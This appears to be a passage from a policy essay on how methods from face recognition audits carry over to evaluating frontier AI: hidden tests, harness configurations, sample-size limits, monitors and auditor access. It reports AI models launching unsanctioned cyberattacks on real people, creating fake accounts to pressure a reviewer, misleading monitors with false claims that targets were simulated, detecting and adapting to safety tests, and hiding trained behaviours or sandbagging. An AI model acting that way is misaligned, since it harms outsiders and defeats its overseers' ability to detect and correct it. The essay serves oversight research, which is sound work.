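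METR's published criticism is evidence that these ties have not silenced it. Gyges's argument about authority is stronger. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, a power that banks do not have over their supervisors.

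## Which audit methods carry over to frontier AI

Outside evaluators of frontier AI can borrow methods from face recognition audits, even though they mostly depend on access that a company can withdraw. Raji and colleagues already cite NIST's vendor test as a model for AI audits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) mentions face recognition audits among those that showed the need to test AI for discrimination. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Kolt and colleagues take precedents from finance and nuclear energy.

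These comparisons concern access, independence and disclosure. The comparisons about hidden test data, configurations, worst results, sample sizes and human review are inferences from the evidence in each field.

### Hidden questions and named results

Like NIST, some testers of frontier AI keep their test material secret and publish results for named systems. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says that ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, reports top scores only on tasks it keeps at least partly private. This makes it harder for developers to train on the answers. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 named models on 544 questions that most people find easy. They published 112 of the questions and kept 432 private.

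Testers of frontier AI have more trouble keeping test material secret from developers than NIST does, because NIST runs each developer's face recognition program itself. A frontier model usually runs on its developer's servers, so the tester has to send the questions there. A contract can forbid the developer to keep them, but outsiders can't easily check that it complies.

A private test isn't necessarily independent either. Kelly and colleagues work at Google, which made seven of the 18 models, and a Google model graded the answers. The results show no obvious favouritism, since OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first. NIST has no such conflict of interest, because it doesn't sell any of the algorithms it ranks.

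Keeping test questions hidden and publishing results by name are still worthwhile for tests of ability and reliability. Publicity probably helped to reduce the errors that *Gender Shades* found, and frontier AI gives companies no reason to care less about their reputation. Tests of dangerous knowledge need more caution, because a detailed ranking of how much each model helps with biological weapons would also be useful to someone who wants that help. The tester could name the models that failed but withhold the tasks and exact scores.

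### Two scores for the same model

ARC-AGI-3 tests a model in unfamiliar environments whose rules it has to work out. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that preceded GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 99.9% in one setup and 62.7% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The gap between the two scores comes from the harness, which The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes as the software around a model that controls its tools and what it remembers between requests. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects, and it scored lower. With an adapter that preserves its reasoning between requests, it scored higher, and the run cost $19,000 instead of $26,000. OpenAI used the higher score in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

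The scores from the standard and adapted harnesses are both valid. The standard harness tests all models on equal terms, while the adapted one may give a score closer to the performance OpenAI's customers can get. A score reported without its harness is hard to interpret, as is a police force's hit rate reported without its threshold.

The case for testing the deployed configuration is weaker for frontier AI because one model can be deployed in so many configurations. British police share one national database and its search algorithm, whereas thousands of businesses build the same frontier model into their own products with different instructions and tools, and no evaluator can test them all.

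Safety testers also have good reasons to examine a configuration that nobody sells. For *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) turned off the filters meant to block such activity so that it could measure what the model would attempt without them. In the simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The result describes the model's tendencies, and a customer can't infer from it how often the finished product would do the same.

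The method therefore carries over with changes. An evaluator should publish the configuration with every score, and test a model at least twice, once with its safeguards off and once as the company sells it. Anyone who uses the model where mistakes could do serious harm should also test their own version. Evaluators should report the date and version number too, because Cognitec was already selling newer software when NPL's results for the police's version came out.

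### The worst result beside the average

Averages can hide large gaps in frontier models, as they did in the products that *Gender Shades* tested. Kelly and colleagues wrote each question in four similar versions and had every model answer each version six times. They used the results to calculate the chance that a model would get 16 answers in a row right, four to each version.

| Model | One answer right | All 16 right | All 16 right, best category | All 16 right, worst category |
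|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3%, maths and algorithms | 88.9%, reasoning and language |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5%, maths and algorithms | 69.9%, vision |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3%, two categories tied | 62.4%, vision |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 92.5% | 68.9% | 93.3%, maths and algorithms | 47.9%, vision |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 79.6%, reasoning and language | 51.5%, vision |

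Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Hydrogen are less than one point apart on single answers, but Fable is 14.5 points ahead on vision and 10 points behind on maths and algorithms. A business that needs a model to read photographs would learn very little from the single-answer scores.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as a group. Face recognition auditors use race, sex and age, which the law protects, but testers of frontier AI invent their own categories, and with enough of them, one will look bad by chance. The reasoning and language category contains only 18 sets of questions, so GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 88.9% has a 95% confidence interval from about 72% to 100%. The questions are also unusually hard for models, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one model got wrong during development, so the scores don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use.

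An audit's scores also depend on how it treats unanswered questions. Kelly and colleagues count a refusal as a failure, much as NIST does with a photo that the software can't process. If they had counted refusals as correct, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% instead of 63.0%. Their choice makes sense for harmless questions, but in a test of dangerous requests, a refusal is often the right answer.

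Evaluators should choose categories before they see the results, and report the score for the worst category with its margin of error. They should also break down results by user group, which *Humanity's First Exam* doesn't do. Giving worse medical advice in Somali than in English is closer to the kind of error face recognition auditors look for than miscounting objects is.

### What 1,000 clean runs can prove

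If a tester gives a model 1,000 opportunities to do something dangerous and it never does, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, by the rule of three. At that rate, a model given a million similar tasks a day would fail about 3,000 times a day. A test of 1,000 runs would miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs about 90% of the time. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take three million runs without a failure.

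Even the 0.3% figure holds only if the runs are independent. NPL's repeated searches for the same volunteers weren't independent, and neither are repeated runs of the same prompt. In *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra gets 97.8% of single answers right. If its mistakes were spread at random, it would answer the same question correctly four times in a row 91.5% of the time, but the measured figure is 97.5%. The model gets a few questions wrong nearly every time and the rest right nearly every time, so repeating a question reveals little.

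The table shows what 1,000 clean runs can establish. The last column takes the most cautious view, that repeating a scenario adds no information.

| Different scenarios | Runs of each | Upper limit if every run counts | Upper limit if only scenarios count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 20 | 50 | 0.3% | 14% |

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes an AISI test with 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Even a model that behaved perfectly in all of them might misbehave in up to 3% of similar situations.

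The rule of three also applies only to situations like those in the test. People who walk past a police camera rarely try to look like someone on the watchlist, but someone who wants a model's help with a crime can try hundreds of prompts and keep the one that works. A random sample of ordinary requests doesn't measure that risk.

Failure rates also vary widely between situations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs (21%) of AISI's July test. At that rate, even a small test could reveal the problem.

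Anthropic also searched its own records for cases in which its models had broken into real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four incidents. In each, a test meant to run offline had mistakenly been connected to the internet. The company's widest search covered about 481 million transcripts, or one incident per 120 million. Its first search covered only about 141,000 transcripts, all from cybersecurity tests in which the model might have had internet access, and found three incidents, or one per 47,000. As with false alerts, which can be counted per face scanned or per alert issued, the choice of denominator makes the same events look common or negligible. The first search also missed the fourth incident because it overlooked a set of transcripts.

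The arithmetic of sample size applies unchanged to frontier AI, and companies should state the upper limit on the failure rate whenever they report no failures. It is much less useful for discovering failures, which takes deliberate attacks and unusual scenarios. Those methods are in turn much less useful for estimating how high the failure rate could be. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which one team examined ten models, some of which might have been hiding their abilities. The exercise exposed weaknesses in detection methods, but the paper says that the exercise "does not provide quantitative guarantees".

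### Testing the people and the monitors

AI companies may rely on a person to approve a model's actions or on a second AI system to monitor them, much as police rely on officers to check the database software's matches. An evaluator can test either safeguard by mixing known dangerous actions in with ordinary ones and counting how many of the dangerous ones get through. The FBI could have tested its reviewers the same way.

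A human safeguard worked in the July incident when the developer whose project Mythos 5 targeted refused the malicious code, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. One refusal doesn't show that other developers would have done the same. The model had also created fake accounts to pressure the developer. Face recognition systems don't do this to their reviewers, so experiments on face matching probably understate how hard this kind of review can be.

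Automated monitors can also be misled if they accept a model's stated reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by claiming, on invalid grounds, that the targets were simulated. They cite Anthropic's conclusion that its monitor would probably have missed the model's behaviour in one of the company's incidents because of such reasoning.

Reviewers of AI often can't know the right answer. Most people can at least compare two faces, but few can tell whether 10,000 lines of code contain a hidden flaw. This limits what human review can achieve, which is a reason to measure how well it works. With the planted cases, the tester knows the right answer even if the reviewer doesn't.

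The law should then require the audit to cover the safeguard. New York City requires employers to have hiring software audited for bias, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules don't specify whether the audit covers the software alone or the whole hiring decision. A vague requirement for frontier AI would let a company choose the easier option. Evaluators would also have to repeat the test for each new model, as police forces should after a software upgrade.

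### A right to records and a duty to publish

A legal right to records would prevent a company from refusing to show them to an evaluator, although it wouldn't by itself prevent redactions like those in METR's assessment of Anthropic. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to examine nuclear facilities on site, and to financial auditors, who see confidential accounts under strict rules. If nuclear facilities and audited companies can protect their secrets during an inspection, AI companies probably can too.

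Evaluators also need enough time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that AISI and the evaluation group Apollo Research each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. NPL took months to analyse its data on the police database software. A right to see records is of little use if it begins only a few days before the model is released.

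A duty to publish everything would be harder to defend. Criminals gain almost nothing from learning that an algorithm often mistakes one Black woman for another, but a detailed account of how a model evaded its monitor could help someone repeat the evasion. AISI and Anthropic found a compromise for the July incident. A few researchers on each side read the full transcripts, a larger group saw redacted versions, and AISI is sharing the material with METR for an independent review. Anthropic had to consent to this arrangement, but a law could make it compulsory.

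An evaluator with legal powers still needs to know what to ask for, as the UK's data protection regulator discovered with the police database test. Publication alone would not have decided who should set the threshold, which police chiefs raised and then lowered again.

The right to records should therefore carry over in full, and companies should also have to list every relevant test they have run. The duty to publish should cover the evaluator's conclusions, the configuration, the number of trials and the reasons for any redaction. A second body with full access could check whether those reasons are sound.

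### How much access is enough

NIST's method lets an auditor run a system but not look inside it. Casper and colleagues call this black-box access and argue that it isn't enough for a rigorous audit of AI. They distinguish it from white-box access, which lets the auditor study a model's internal calculations and train it further, and from "outside-the-box" access to documents, training data and details of how the company uses the model.

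The main argument for giving auditors white-box access, meaning access to a model's internals, is that nobody can try every possible input, so queries can prove that a fault exists but not that it doesn't. An auditor who wants to know whether a model changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users can use queries only to collect examples and look for a pattern. With white-box access, the auditor could check whether the model's internal state contains any trace of the user's politics. Finding none would be much better evidence that the model isn't adapting to them. An auditor who can train the model further can also bring back dangerous abilities that the developer has only suppressed.

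*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* makes the more modest claim that auditors almost always need to be able to query a model, because the same training data and methods can produce models that behave differently. This makes query access a minimum and leaves open how much more access an auditor needs.

The best evidence against Casper and colleagues comes from a later experiment, *AuditBench*. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and to deny it when asked. They gave an AI investigator different tools and counted how often one of its ten guesses was right. With ordinary chat, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which used a second AI system to write many varied texts for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools for looking inside the model did worse than the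 three best query tools, and one reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

This seriously challenges the idea that more access automatically makes an audit better. But the investigator was a small AI model that often used its tools badly, and an experienced researcher might have got more from the internal data. The best query tools also went beyond what a customer can do in a chat window. Even with the best of them, 42% of attempts failed, so the experiment doesn't show that queries are enough.

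Charnock and colleagues propose that auditors' access depend on how much a model has changed. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while white-box access would suit a model far more capable than its predecessors. This would be more specific than the European code of practice, which asks only for "appropriate" access. Access should also depend on the claim being tested. NPL could prove that the police database software was biased without seeing its code, but queries can't establish a company's claim that its model has no dangerous hidden behaviour.

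### No fixed list of uses

Face recognition software has one task, and a tester who knows who is in the photos can mark every answer right or wrong. A general model is harder to mark because it may do anything from writing software to giving legal advice, and many of its tasks have no single right answer. Kelly and colleagues limited themselves to simple questions with short answers, and still discarded 115 of 251 sets of questions after checking for ambiguities and other faults.

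Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then both at Princeton University, make a stronger claim in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argue that safety depends largely on the context in which people use a model, so nobody can establish it by examining the model alone. For example, a model that writes a persuasive email may have no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster.

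Face recognition supports much of this view, since the same algorithm's error rates depend on the threshold and the database.

But tests of the model alone are still useful. The police learned from NPL's results which groups might face more errors before anyone counted errors in real searches. If a model attacks outsiders in many different simulations, every business that gives it internet access has reason to be careful. An auditor can't certify that a general model is safe, but can say which uses and configurations the evidence covers. A company that wants to use the model for something else would need more evidence.

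### Models that recognise a test

A face recognition algorithm gives the same two photos the same score in a laboratory as on the street, but a frontier model may behave differently in a test than in real use. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Recognising the test may also partly explain why newer Claude models attacked less often when AISI (2026) replayed the July incident. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of some of their results because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the findings.

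Keeping the questions secret stops a model from memorising the answers, but the model can still recognise an artificial scenario as a test, even one it has never seen before.

Models also mistake real situations for simulated ones. Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and then attacked them. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. Good behaviour in the same circumstances deserves less trust, because it may not carry over to real use.

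Auditors can't replace a test by asking a model what it would do. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July scenario with added evidence that the developer was a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 usually said, if asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. Five of the other six models they examined also frequently attacked after giving similar answers.

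More realistic tests can make it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes scenarios that the models tested could not reliably distinguish from real use. Newer models may be better at telling the difference, so evaluators should check for this in every evaluation. They could report how often a model wrote that it was being tested, and give separate results for the runs in which it didn't. This would still miss a model that recognised a test but didn't write that it had.

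### Harms that must not happen even once

Police forces can reasonably learn about errors after they happen, from records of live face recognition, because a false alert usually takes up no more than a few minutes of someone's time. Audits of such records, together with the incident reports that Raji and colleagues propose, suit frontier AI mistakes that are frequent but do limited harm, such as bad advice or faulty code.

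Audit methods that calculate an error rate from real cases don't suit a model that could help someone release a deadly virus. Nobody can wait for even a few such cases, so evaluators have to gather evidence before deployment, from simulations and from experiments on parts of the problem. This evidence is always indirect, as it would be if police had to decide whether to use live face recognition without ever having tried it on a street.

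Testing can also cause harm. NPL's volunteers risked only their time, but AISI's July test reached real people. An evaluator of frontier AI therefore has to secure the test as well as design it, and someone must have the power to delay a release while the results are uncertain. Face recognition audits offer little guidance on that power because most began after police were already using the software.
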